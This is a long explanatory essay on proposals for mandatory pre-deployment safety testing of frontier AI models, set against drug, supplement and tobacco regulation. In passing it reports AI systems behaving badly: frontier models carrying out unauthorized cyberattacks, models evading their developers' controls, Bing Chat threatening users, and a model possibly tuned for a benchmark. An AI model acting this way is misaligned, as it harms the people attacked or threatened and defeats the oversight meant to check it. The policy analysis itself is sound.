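# Mandatory safety testing before AI models are released, and the comparison with drug and tobacco regulation

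## How the law decides whether a product may be sold

Mandatory pre-deployment testing is a proposal to make developers of the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour before the public can use them. Stricter versions would also require a government agency to approve the release. Supporters usually draw comparisons with other products. They note that a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and they cite the history of tobacco as a warning about industries that control the evidence on their own goods. United States federal law has no such requirement for AI. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on oversight. In December the Associated Press reported that several bills were circulating in Congress without a clear consensus on what might become law (*Beyond Nvidia,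 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

Mandatory safety testing before AI models are released is often called "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration. The phrase is not very helpful, because the FDA regulates heart valves and vitamin pills under almost opposite rules.

### Models, deployment and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines "near" as at most a year behind the best model on a wide range of capability benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Under both definitions, a model can stop counting as a frontier model without changing, because rivals have overtaken it, which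 does not happen to a drug. Early regulations instead used a fixed proxy, the amount of training a model had gone through, which *Frontier AI Auditing* cites as a good example of how a proxy goes wrong.

Deployment means making a model available for use. It is external when customers get the model and internal when only the developer uses it. A pre-deployment test is a risk assessment completed before external deployment, so a developer may have used the model in-house for months before any test is due.

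Testers would look mostly for cyberattack capabilities and help with weapons. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November 2026, would have the National Security Agency examine models for serious cyber capabilities and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A rival draft from the AI company Anthropic, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, adds a test for whether a model evades its developer's controls. The Associated Press notes that frontier models have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. Neither proposal lists harm to ordinary users, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also had testers look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, as quoted in Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

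### Four ways to treat a risky product

The strictest treatment is to require approval before sale, as with prescription drugs. The FDA explains in its consumer guide *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?* that, with rare exceptions, nobody may market a new drug in the United States until the agency has approved it. The manufacturer runs the laboratory, animal and human tests, and FDA experts judge the results. Carpenter and Ezell define this kind of regime as one in which the regulator both requires testing before release and uses the resulting data to decide whether to allow the release.

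Cars are sold under self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a car meets the federal safety standards and needs no approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Instead, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency buys new cars from dealers and sends them to contract laboratories for testing, and it has run a programme of this sort since 1968. A failed test leads to an investigation, which can end in a recall. During the investigation, the manufacturer may review the results and examine the car. Self-certification requires standards to exist first, and the federal ones cover items from brake hoses to school-bus seats. The published test procedures may be less strict than the standards themselves, so a manufacturer that prepares its cars only to pass those tests has no guarantee that they comply.

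Disclosure duties are lighter still. The FDA does not approve the nutrition label on a box of cereal, but its regulations specify what most food labels must contain, and anything else the maker prints there must be truthful. A very sugary cereal is lawful if the sugar figure is right. Biden's order similarly required developers of certain AI models to report test results to the government, but the reporting duty did not involve an approval decision.

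The law can also hold manufacturers liable after a product causes harm. A shop can sell a stepladder without a federal agency approving it first, but if a rung snaps, the injured buyer can sue, and the threat of a lawsuit should keep manufacturers careful. Critics of AI licensing often say that such liability would be enough. Carpenter and Ezell answer that many fields combine several forms of regulation. Drugs, for example, are subject to approval, compulsory labelling and lawsuits. Lawsuits alone are a weak safeguard when the feared harm is a biological weapon, because courts can only award compensation afterwards, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it had paid the victims.

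Buyers often confuse these regimes. *Regulation of Dietary Supplements*, a report for the US Congress, cites a 2014 FDA survey in which more than half of the people taking vitamin and mineral supplements wrongly thought the government had approved the products before they were sold.

### Three choices inside any regime

The law must first decide who bears the burden of proof. The side that bears it must produce the evidence, and loses if the evidence is not good enough. The company bears the burden for a new drug, but the government bears it in court for a supplement. The U.S. Code's *Title 21* provides that in those cases "the United States shall bear the burden of proof on each element."

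The ephedra case shows how much that sentence matters. Ephedrine alkaloids are stimulants with effects like those of adrenaline, and in the 1980s and 1990s manufacturers promoted supplements containing them for weight loss and athletic performance. During the 1990s the FDA received reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths among users. In 1997 the agency proposed warning labels and dose limits, then withdrew part of the plan after Congress's auditors urged further investigation. It banned the supplements only after a seven-year inquiry, by which time it had about 19,000 reports of adverse events. This account comes from the Department of Justice's brief in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*, which defended the ban before the Supreme Court in 2007.

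Good clinical data on ephedra barely existed because the law did not require makers to test a supplement before selling it. With deaths already on file, the FDA thought it unethical to sponsor trials, so it commissioned a researcher to extrapolate from studies of epinephrine. He concluded that 9 milligrams a day might be dangerous. A district court was not persuaded by the analysis, which it called a hypothetical mathematical model, and held that the government could not meet its burden by saying that nobody could identify a safe dose. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2006. The brief gives one side's account, but whoever was right about ephedra, the party with the burden of proof is the one with a reason to do the research. Supplement makers don't carry that burden, so a lack of evidence leaves their products on the market, when it would keep a drug off.

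The second choice is the standard that the evidence has to meet, and the FDA alone uses at least four:

- A food additive must be safe for its intended use.
- A drug must be safe enough given the benefit, meaning that its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use. This is a benefit-risk standard.
- Many catheters need only be close enough to a device already lawfully on sale, which is called substantial equivalence.
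- A new tobacco product faces a population standard, which weighs risks and benefits for users and non-users together. The FDA says flatly that no tobacco product is safe, so a simple safety test would refuse every cigarette.

Very small differences in wording can decide whether the law weighs a product's risks against its benefits. The supplement law forbids products that pose a "significant or unreasonable" risk, and in the ephedra case two courts disagreed about the word "unreasonable". The district court saw no need to compare risks with benefits. The appeals court held that "unreasonable" requires that comparison, and that ephedra's risks outweighed its only benefit, modest short-term weight loss.

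The third choice, which gets much less attention, is what happens if the regulator does not answer in time. Under the American drug law of 1938, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. The FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments* records that Congress then required the agency to make an affirmative decision. In an FDA consumer update, Margaret Hamburg, a later head of the agency, counted the old default among the 1938 law's serious shortcomings. The rule for new chemicals changed in a similar way half a century later. According to the law firm K&L Gates (2016), a new chemical could once go to market if the Environmental Protection Agency did not reject it within 90 days, but since 2016 the agency has had to make a finding.

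So Congress has twice changed the default from allowing a sale when the agency doesn't respond to forbidding it. The American AI Security Act would return to the older default, since it lets a developer deploy if the government misses its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension. A reasonable argument for this is that an agency with too few reviewers can otherwise keep a useful product from people by doing nothing, and no official ever has to defend the decision. But under the Act, the same understaffed agency would let dangerous products through when it missed the deadline.

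### One inhaler, several verdicts

Suppose a trial tests an inhaler that keeps night drivers awake. In the trial, 1,000 drivers use the inhaler and another 1,000 use a dummy. Fifty inhaler users nod off at the wheel, compared with 90 in the dummy group. Six inhaler users develop an irregular heartbeat, compared with three in the dummy group. The difference in heartbeat cases is weak evidence of harm, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about three fewer cases per thousand users to about nine more.

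Regulators in two neighbouring countries have the same results for the inhaler. In one country, it may stay on sale unless the government proves that it harms the heart. The government cannot prove this with these figures, so shops keep selling it. In the other, the maker has to prove that the inhaler is safe, and the law does not mention benefits. The maker cannot rule out nine extra heart cases per thousand, so the regulator refuses to allow its sale.

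Even with the burden of proof on the maker, the outcome can depend on the standard. The inhaler probably passes a benefit-risk standard, because forty fewer drivers per thousand fall asleep and the best estimate of the harm is three extra heart cases. If it only has to be no worse than what is on sale, and an older inhaler causes seven heart cases per thousand, it passes easily, and nobody checks whether the older one should be on sale. Under a population standard, the maker would have to find out how many students would start using the inhaler before exams, which the trial cannot show. If the regulator's statisticians are still arguing on day 60, the maker can sell the inhaler under the 1938 rule but must keep waiting under the 1962 rule.

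### Compulsory testing and compulsory permission

One can support compulsory testing of AI models without believing that their release should need permission, though arguments about AI often combine the two claims. Carpenter and Ezell point out that many regulations require tests, audits or disclosure without requiring approval. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of AI governance, grades pre-deployment assessment separately from approval, licensing or filing rules, so a top grade for testing does not require an approval rule. The rules for infant formula fall in between. A manufacturer must send the FDA a submission at least 90 days before marketing a new formula. The agency reviews the submission and may object, but it does not approve the formula.

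Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models and submit to independent evaluation, but not to get approval before release. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model. This resembles the supplement rule in that the government still has to prove the danger, but it fills that rule's worst gap by requiring someone to collect evidence. Other proposals are harder to classify. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI has asked for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which could be tests that a developer must run or tests that it must pass. Senate negotiators want a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, but that would not necessarily make every release wait for approval.

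A rule that requires official approval faces some different objections from one that only requires companies to test and publish the results. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that waiting for officials' approval has held back promising medicines. That objection applies to requiring approval, but largely not to requiring testing and publication. Doubts about whether the tests measure anything useful apply to both.

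Separating the testing requirement from the veto has a drawback, though. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two reinforce each other, because a company that needs approval will test more, and closer to the regulator's specifications, than it would by choice. They cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. The study covers only one year's drugs, and a law with substantial fines might do better, but the result suggests that a testing requirement needs some other penalty when the regulator can't refuse approval.

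### Four positions

Four positions on AI follow from these choices. Supporters of the drug model want developers to prove their case to a regulator that can refuse approval. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar proposal in 2023 Senate testimony, quoted by the AI Now Institute, when he asked for a licensing agency and for tests that a model must pass before deployment. Those who draw lessons from tobacco care most about who produces the evidence, and do not want a company to be the main source of facts about the harm its product does to users and everyone else. Advocates of engineering assurance look to aircraft certification and nuclear licensing, two of the regulatory models in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). They would have each developer make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Opponents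 of required approval before release, such as the policy writers Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, expect it to cause technological stagnation, and many of them would rather rely on self-regulation and on liability after harm.

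## The case for approving AI models as drugs are approved

The FDA decides on a new drug only after years of testing. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of this kind of regulation comes from the experiments done before the decision. The stronger argument for "an FDA for AI" is about these experiments, though people who ask for one are usually thinking of the power to refuse approval.

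### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first studies a promising compound in the laboratory and then in animals, to find out which doses are poisonous and whether people could reasonably take it. Before testing the drug in people, the company must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA, describing the drug and the planned tests. The FDA has up to 30 days to review the application, according to Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models that borrows from aircraft and drug approval. An ethics board also reviews the plan. Because the FDA knows about a trial before anyone knows the result, it is harder for a company to run five trials and report only the one that went well.

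Human drug trials have three phases. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop give the usual sizes in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. Phase 1 tends to involve fewer than 100 people, often healthy ones, and runs for several months while researchers look for a safe dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take the drug for up to two years, and researchers find out whether it works and what side effects it has. In phase 3, researchers test effectiveness and side effects again in up to 3,000 people over one to four years. Companies use the results of each phase to plan the next, which is partly why the whole process takes so long.

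A drug trial with 3,000 participants can miss rare but serious side effects. If none of the participants suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases. A drug with that rate would cause 10,000 cases among ten million users.

The company then submits a new drug application, a huge dossier of trial results, manufacturing data and proposed labelling. FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide. In that time they can inspect records and sites, consult an outside committee, and ask for more evidence if unpersuaded. They often decide without knowing whether the drug helps patients live longer. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields most or all new drugs are now approved on the basis of surrogate endpoints. These are measurements, such as tumour growth, used in place of illness and death because they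 are available sooner.

After approving a drug, the FDA often requires more trials, known as phase 4. It also collects reports of adverse events, inspects factories and regulates advertising, and it can demand a new label or take the drug off the market.

### How proof of safety and effectiveness became law

The American drug law of 1906 mostly regulated labels. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, describes it as a response to journalists' exposés of "patent medicines" with dangerous ingredients. The law let the government remove a bad drug only after it had gone on sale.

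In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. According to *Certified Safe*, the company's laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates across the country. A month later doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. A laboratory of the American Medical Association ran the first toxicity test and found diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the medicine, but more than 100 people died, many of them children. The agency's legal ground for seizing the stock was that the name "elixir" implied the medicine contained alcohol, which it didn't.

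Massengill had tested its product only for qualities that customers would notice as soon as they tasted it, and the law didn't require further testing. The following year Congress prohibited companies from marketing a new drug until they had sent the FDA an application showing that it was safe.

The second disaster happened mostly abroad, where doctors gave pregnant women thalidomide for morning sickness and many of their babies had severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug, though *Certified Safe* reports 17 abnormal births in the United States. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs were effective.

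Thalidomide is an odd argument for requiring proof that a drug works, because the drug was dangerous and Frances Kelsey, an FDA official, had already blocked it under the 1938 safety rule. The AI Now Institute explains the requirement partly by politics, since Kelsey's refusal raised the FDA's public standing and helped justify giving it more power. But the requirement also makes sense on its own, because nearly every useful drug harms someone, and a regulator can't judge how much harm to accept without knowing what the drug achieves.

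### What supporters want for AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that he wanted an FDA-like regime that "evaluates large-scale deployment, balancing risks and benefit" (quoted in Carpenter and Ezell). This is a fairly accurate description of what the FDA does with drugs.

Kevin Hassett's version in May 2026 was less accurate but got more attention, because he directs the White House's National Economic Council. He said that models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". That would be a stricter test than drugs face. The FDA approves chemotherapy, which nobody has proven safe, because untreated cancer is usually worse. The White House then retreated from Hassett's remark, and the accord President Trump signed in September was voluntary. An essay opposing the idea, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, grants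 only that the demand for proof of safety "sounds comforting".

Stein and Dunlop make the most careful argument for moving the burden of proof to AI developers. They compare foundation models, general-purpose models on which other companies build products, mainly with the riskiest class of medical devices rather than with drugs. They judge these models to be at least as novel and complex as those devices, and potentially as dangerous. A flaw in one model can spread to thousands of products, possibly before anyone has traced its source, and the developer knows far more about the model than any official does. They conclude that approval should be required once a risk is visible but before it has spread, which for most risks means before the model goes on sale.

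They propose to begin with light approval requirements and heavy disclosure, and to tighten the requirements as officials learn. They don't claim that regulators already know what to require. The Ada Lovelace Institute also concedes that compliance costs could protect the largest companies from competition, and that the FDA judges products for narrow uses, which general-purpose models don't have. My reservation is that an agency learns from reviewing models only if it sees some fail, and developers won't submit models they expect to fail. But officials would still learn more from even a weak first application than they do from a launch announcement.

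The usual alternative to mandatory approval is a voluntary promise from AI companies. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* reports that companies have already broken such promises, and it quotes Andrew Strait, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, who wrote that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies". But a law could make the promises binding without giving a regulator a veto over releases, so the case for a veto needs a further argument about how companies behave.

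### Why a veto leads to more testing

Carpenter and Ezell argue that companies test more when a regulator can veto their products, because a regulator usually wants stronger evidence than a company does before a product goes on sale.

In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its new model is harmless. Releasing the model would bring in $500 million, but if it turned out to be harmful, lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company $1 billion. Releasing it untested is therefore worth $300 million on average. A test that would settle the question costs $150 million. If the company ran the test, it would release the model only if it was harmless. That is worth 80% of $500 million, or $400 million, which leaves $250 million after paying for the test. On average, the company makes $50 million more by not testing.

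If a regulator has a veto, the company can no longer release the model untested. It must choose between testing, which leaves it with $250 million, and earning nothing, so it tests. It would pay up to $400 million for the test, which would be worth only $100 million to it without the veto.

The example favors the veto because it assumes a test that can settle whether the model is safe. The company would pay just as readily for a useless test if the regulator accepted it. If a good test cost $450 million, the company would abandon a model that was probably harmless, the kind of loss opponents of approval care most about.

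A second incentive is the need to get the next product approved. Drug companies earn more from their newest drugs than from older ones, partly because patents expire. Even a very profitable company therefore needs a good reputation with the FDA, which can improve its chances of approval and shorten the wait. I think this incentive would carry over to AI fairly well. A frontier developer's best model soon has rivals, so the company would always be preparing another one to submit for approval.

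The AI Now Institute values drug regulation chiefly for the information it produces. In a memo written after a meeting of experts on the FDA and on AI, the institute says that much of the drug industry was once as opaque as the AI industry is now. The law made companies pay for research into how drugs work, and a field of expertise grew up around the results. A 2007 law went further by requiring the FDA to share the analysis behind its approvals, and companies to share some of their data. On this view, even a refused application has value, because scientists learn from it. But the institute thinks the drug model suits particular applications of AI best, and it acknowledges that nobody may be able to list all the harms of a general-purpose model in advance.

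### A drug-style process for a frontier model

*Certified Safe* gives the fullest account of how approval might work in practice. Salvador takes most of the structure from aircraft certification and adds some principles from drug trials. An imaginary Federal AI Administration would oversee any model that its developer plans to train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a level no model had passed when Salvador wrote. The process has five stages, and the developer needs the regulator's agreement at the end of each of the first four.

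In the first stage, ideation, the developer discusses its plans with the agency and reports how much computing power it expects to use. In the second stage, before training, the developer submits the model's design and data, a timetable, its safety and security measures, and forecasts of what the model will be able to do at set points during training. If officials find the forecasts unreasonable, they are unlikely to let training begin.

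In the third stage, training, the developer saves and evaluates intermediate versions of the model. If the model is much more capable than forecast, the developer has to revise its forecasts and may have to tighten security. In extreme cases, a supervising board can pause the run. During training, the two sides also list requirements for the finished model and plan experiments to show that it meets them.

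The fourth stage is closest to the FDA's review. The developer runs the experiments, trying to elicit the model's worst behaviour, and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. Officials get full access to the model and repeat a sample of the experiments, ideally without telling the developer which ones. If they are satisfied, they issue a document stating how the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. In the fifth stage, after deployment, the developer re-tests the model and reports incidents, and the agency can inspect the company or withdraw permission.

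Salvador argues for requiring approval before training because a trained model can be stolen. This is stricter than drug regulation, since the FDA doesn't license chemists to design molecules. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will take it and use it. A trained model, however, is a computer file, and a foreign state that copies the file has the model even if the developer never meant to release it.

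The table sets the drug process beside the AI proposals.

| Stage for a drug | Proposed counterpart for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Early meetings with the FDA | Talks with the regulator and a report of planned computing power (*Certified Safe*); notice of large training runs (Ada Lovelace Institute) |
| Animal tests | None |
| Investigational application before human trials | Authorization to begin training (*Certified Safe*) |
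| Phase 1: a safe dose in a small group | None; tests of half-trained versions come closest, but they involve no gradual exposure of people |
| Phase 2: first evidence that the drug works | None |
| Phase 3: large trials of benefit and harm | Agreed experiments on the finished model (*Certified Safe*); outside audits and perhaps trials in realistic conditions (Ada Lovelace Institute). These look for harm, with no matching proof of benefit |
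| Dossier | Test results, with an argument that the model meets each requirement (*Certified Safe*) |
| Approval for stated uses | Permission for stated kinds of deployment (*Certified Safe*) |
| Prescription by doctors | None |
| Phase 4 trials and adverse event reports | Repeated evaluations, incident reports and inspections (*Certified Safe*); a complaints ombudsman (Ada Lovelace Institute) |
| Withdrawal from sale | Suspension or loss of permission (*Certified Safe*); duties on hosting companies to restrict or retire harmful models (Ada Lovelace Institute) |

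The most important thing missing is evidence of benefit. Without it, a regulator will probably either reject too many models or set an arbitrary threshold. The AI Now Institute wants developers to show what problem a system addresses and what good it does, and argues that benefit to society should count for more than profit or growth. That approach seems right for a tool that sorts hospital patients, but I find it hard to imagine it working for a general-purpose model, whose uses range from preparing tax returns to writing children's stories.

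A doctor can decline to prescribe an approved drug and an insurer can decline to pay for it, so patients have some protection from an FDA mistake. AI models have no prescriber and only early versions of such checks.

Salvador rates several of the difficulties as "deep", meaning that approval can't succeed without much more work. One is that a company might use a model internally without permission, or deploy a different model from the one it submitted. Another is drawing up the list of requirements. *Certified Safe* doesn't include one, and Salvador says in a footnote that a sufficient list would probably be longer than the whole report. This is a large omission, because the regulator would have to define "safe" in those requirements.

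### What makes approval work for drugs

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make approval workable for drugs:

- Regulators can identify the product. It is a molecule, and the experiences of thousands of patients add up to evidence because they all took the same one.
- They can identify the companies. Drug research is expensive, and a company has to claim its molecule openly in order to patent it.
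- Researchers can measure the risks. They have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, for example, so they know how to detect it and can estimate how likely it is.
- Officials can see whether a company is testing its product, because it must register a drug before studying it in people.
- Companies can't easily develop and sell a drug in secret. Insurers, for instance, generally pay only for drugs on their lists.
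- The industry is small enough to watch, and doctors and other health professionals help to enforce the rules.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. The leading developers are well known, and the largest training runs need so much computing power that officials could probably detect them. But customers can modify a model after release, which makes the product harder to define. AI also has less oversight than other industries. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

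Carpenter and Ezell's greatest doubts are about enforcing the rules and measuring risk. Drug reviewers work with large samples and with injuries they know how to recognize. No one has an established indicator for an AI catastrophe that has never happened, and testers tend to look for scenarios they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of financial regulators before the 2008 crisis, whose stress tests of institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

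These doubts are a stronger argument against copying the FDA's system immediately than against building towards something like it, because several of the conditions that make drug approval work came partly from regulation. Officials can observe drug trials because the law requires registration, and an AI law could require the same. A law could do less to make AI risks measurable, since Congress can fund research into them but can't guarantee that it will succeed. Drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form, with help from advances in statistics and pharmacology.

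Drug regulation also advanced through disasters. Stein and Dunlop quote a co-founder of an AI think tank as saying that clear examples of harm led the FDA to put the burden of proof on developers. Waiting for the AI equivalent of the 1937 poisonings would be a poor plan if the first disaster is very large. Carpenter and Ezell raise this as a problem for the gradual learning they prefer, but they don't really solve it.

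### Vioxx and the unfinished studies

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. The next year Merck published a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, in which people taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck explained the difference by saying that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA did not get the result onto the drug's label until 2002. Millions of people had used Vioxx by September 2004, when Merck withdrew it after a second trial found that people taking the drug had heart attacks and strokes at about twice the rate of those taking a placebo.

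Heart attacks are common at the age when people take painkillers for arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect the drug. Researchers found the harm only by comparing large groups of patients. An AI model that made fraud or cyberattacks somewhat more common could also be hard to detect, because both are already common, and researchers would have no group of people who hadn't been exposed to it for comparison.

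The drug regime is weakest after approval, as the incentive argument predicts. Once a drug is on sale, another study can cost the company money and produce bad news. For example, only eight of the unfulfilled commitments for drugs approved in 2008, described in the first section, had reached the FDA for review after five years. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies also leave many important pre-approval trials unreported. Industry funding may make the agency more timid. The AI Now Institute points out that industry fees help pay for FDA reviews, and that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay those fees.

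Supporters can reply that imperfect approval still produces evidence, and the comparison with ephedra supports them. No approval rule had required the supplement makers to run trials, so the government had to argue from studies of a different drug. With Vioxx, randomized trials measured the harm directly. The approval rule contributed to the second trial, which tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, because Merck would have needed the FDA's permission to sell the drug for that purpose.

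I find the reply convincing as a defence of required trials but less so as a defence of the regulator, because four years passed between the first warning about Vioxx and its withdrawal. Merck also paid for both Vioxx trials and supplied the reassuring explanation of the first, and the FDA had no trial of its own to set against it. A similar delay could matter more for AI, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

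## What tobacco regulation teaches, and where the comparison fails

Merck published the trial that first counted against Vioxx, but American cigarette companies kept much of what they knew about smoking in private files for decades and paid for research intended to make the dangers of smoking seem unsettled. People who compare AI with tobacco usually have this concealment in mind, but two other parts of tobacco's history matter just as much to anyone drafting a testing law. Since 2009, the FDA has reviewed new tobacco products under a standard that Congress wrote for products nobody can prove safe. And for about forty years, the results of an official laboratory test encouraged smokers to believe, wrongly, that some cigarettes were much less harmful than others.

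### What the cigarette companies knew

By the mid-1950s researchers had good evidence that smoking kills. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. In January 1954 tobacco companies had placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, which claimed there was no proof of harm and promised money for research. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product," but according to the report, the companies were also privately funding studies that confirmed the danger.

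Some companies also deliberately limited what they learned about the effects of smoking. In 1970 R.J. Reynolds closed the laboratory, nicknamed the Mouse House, where its scientists were studying what smoke did to animals.

Delay helped the tobacco companies almost as much as winning the scientific argument would have. The first federal warning, in 1966, said only that cigarettes "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied for that line and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. The weak federal rule then overrode stronger efforts by the states.

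The files became public mainly through lawsuits. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general. Bommasani and colleagues put the cost at $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The federal government sued separately in 1999 under a racketeering law written to fight organized crime. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to defraud the public. She found that they had lied about disease, addiction and second-hand smoke, and had falsely denied adjusting nicotine levels and marketing to young people. She also found that they had sold "light" cigarettes as a healthier choice while knowing that they weren't.

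An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009, but the penalty was light. The government had asked for $280 billion in past profits, but the court had ruled that out in an earlier appeal. Kessler instead ordered the companies to publish corrections, and they argued over the wording until 2017. Lawsuits eventually established the truth, but about half a century after the companies began denying it.

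### The same suspicion about AI companies

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe a "deny and delay" playbook that industries followed over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unattributed quotations from people who argued that the evidence was too thin to justify action, and ask the reader to guess which one is about AI. The first is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, the second from a 2024 letter by members of Congress criticizing a California AI bill, and the third from a 1990 paper against acting on climate change.

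The quiz is less damning than it looks, because honest doubters and paid ones both ask for evidence. The important question is whether that evidence already exists. The doctor who testified in 1965 was disputing a Surgeon General's report from the year before, which was based on large studies of people who had died. Nobody has comparable data on mass-casualty attacks with AI, so a person who points this out may be right.

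Casper and colleagues answer this well by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. By their definitions, a duty to test is process regulation and a veto over release is substantive, so their argument supports mandatory testing much better than it supports requiring permission to release a model.

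Without a duty to keep records, a company has good reason not to write down its safety concerns. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to businesses about how an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw can give a future plaintiff evidence. They would let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its rivals, so that keeping few records would also be a legal risk.

Another worry is who pays the researchers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, compares the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Hiscott's essay *Smokescreen* (2025), in the magazine AI Frontiers, reports that 88% of AI faculty at a handful of prestigious universities had at some point taken money from a large technology company or worked for one. The figure is high partly because the definition is broad enough to count a single award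 years ago the same as a salary, and most computer scientists with such a history are presumably not hiding anything. Hiscott gives a better example in a report that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a public benchmark and released a different one.

Casper and colleagues make a similar charge against their opponents. They complain that an earlier article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors. (The article now notes that several authors have unlisted affiliations.) Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California Report, which uses the tobacco story to argue for more disclosure. The two camps seem to be closer on disclosure than the accusation suggests.

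Hiscott concedes an important difference between the industries. Unlike the cigarette executives of 1954, some leading figures in AI publicize the risks of their own products. Hiscott offers the cynical explanation that companies talk up the danger so that regulators will turn to them for guidance. Bommasani and colleagues also say they do not mean to equate the motives of AI companies with those of tobacco companies, and note that many developers have published safety frameworks.

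That explanation is hard to test because sincere and scheming executives would say the same things. Asking to be regulated doesn't settle it either. Philip Morris supported the 2009 tobacco law, which its competitors called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because restrictions on new products and advertising would protect the market leader. How a company handles a specific, embarrassing result is a better sign of candour, since it is harder for an executive to admit that a model about to go on sale failed a test than to say that AI in general might be catastrophic. Casper and colleagues note that when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

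The case for independent testing therefore assumes only that a company knows more about its product than anyone else and loses money by sharing the worst of it, which can be true even if AI executives are honest. Copying drug regulation would solve only part of this problem, because drug companies run and pay for their own trials. Bommasani and colleagues add that disclosure is not enough, since the tobacco companies confused the public even about published research. They want outsiders to verify developers' claims.

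### A standard for products that nobody can prove safe

In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes under the law for drugs and medical devices. The Supreme Court blocked the attempt in 2000, by five votes to four. Under that law the agency could allow only products that were safe for their intended use, and it had found that cigarettes were deadly. If the law covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them, and the majority thought Congress had clearly never intended a ban.

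The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 instead requires a company to show that selling its new product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025) explains. Under this standard, the population standard from the first section, the FDA must consider how likely current users are to quit tobacco and how likely other people are to start.

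The idea is easiest to see with e-cigarettes, which are harmful but less harmful than smoking. Let *S* be the number of smokers who switch completely, and *N* the number of people who take up vaping and would otherwise have used nothing. Let *C* be the yearly harm from smoking and *E* the yearly harm from vaping. In the simplest version, the population gains if

*S* × (*C* − *E*) > *N* × *E*.

If vaping does a tenth of the harm of smoking, one smoker who switches makes up for nine newcomers, but if it does three tenths, one switcher makes up for only about two. The real calculation is more complicated, because some people do both and some teenagers go on from vaping to cigarettes, but this simple version shows why a product can harm every newcomer and still pass review.

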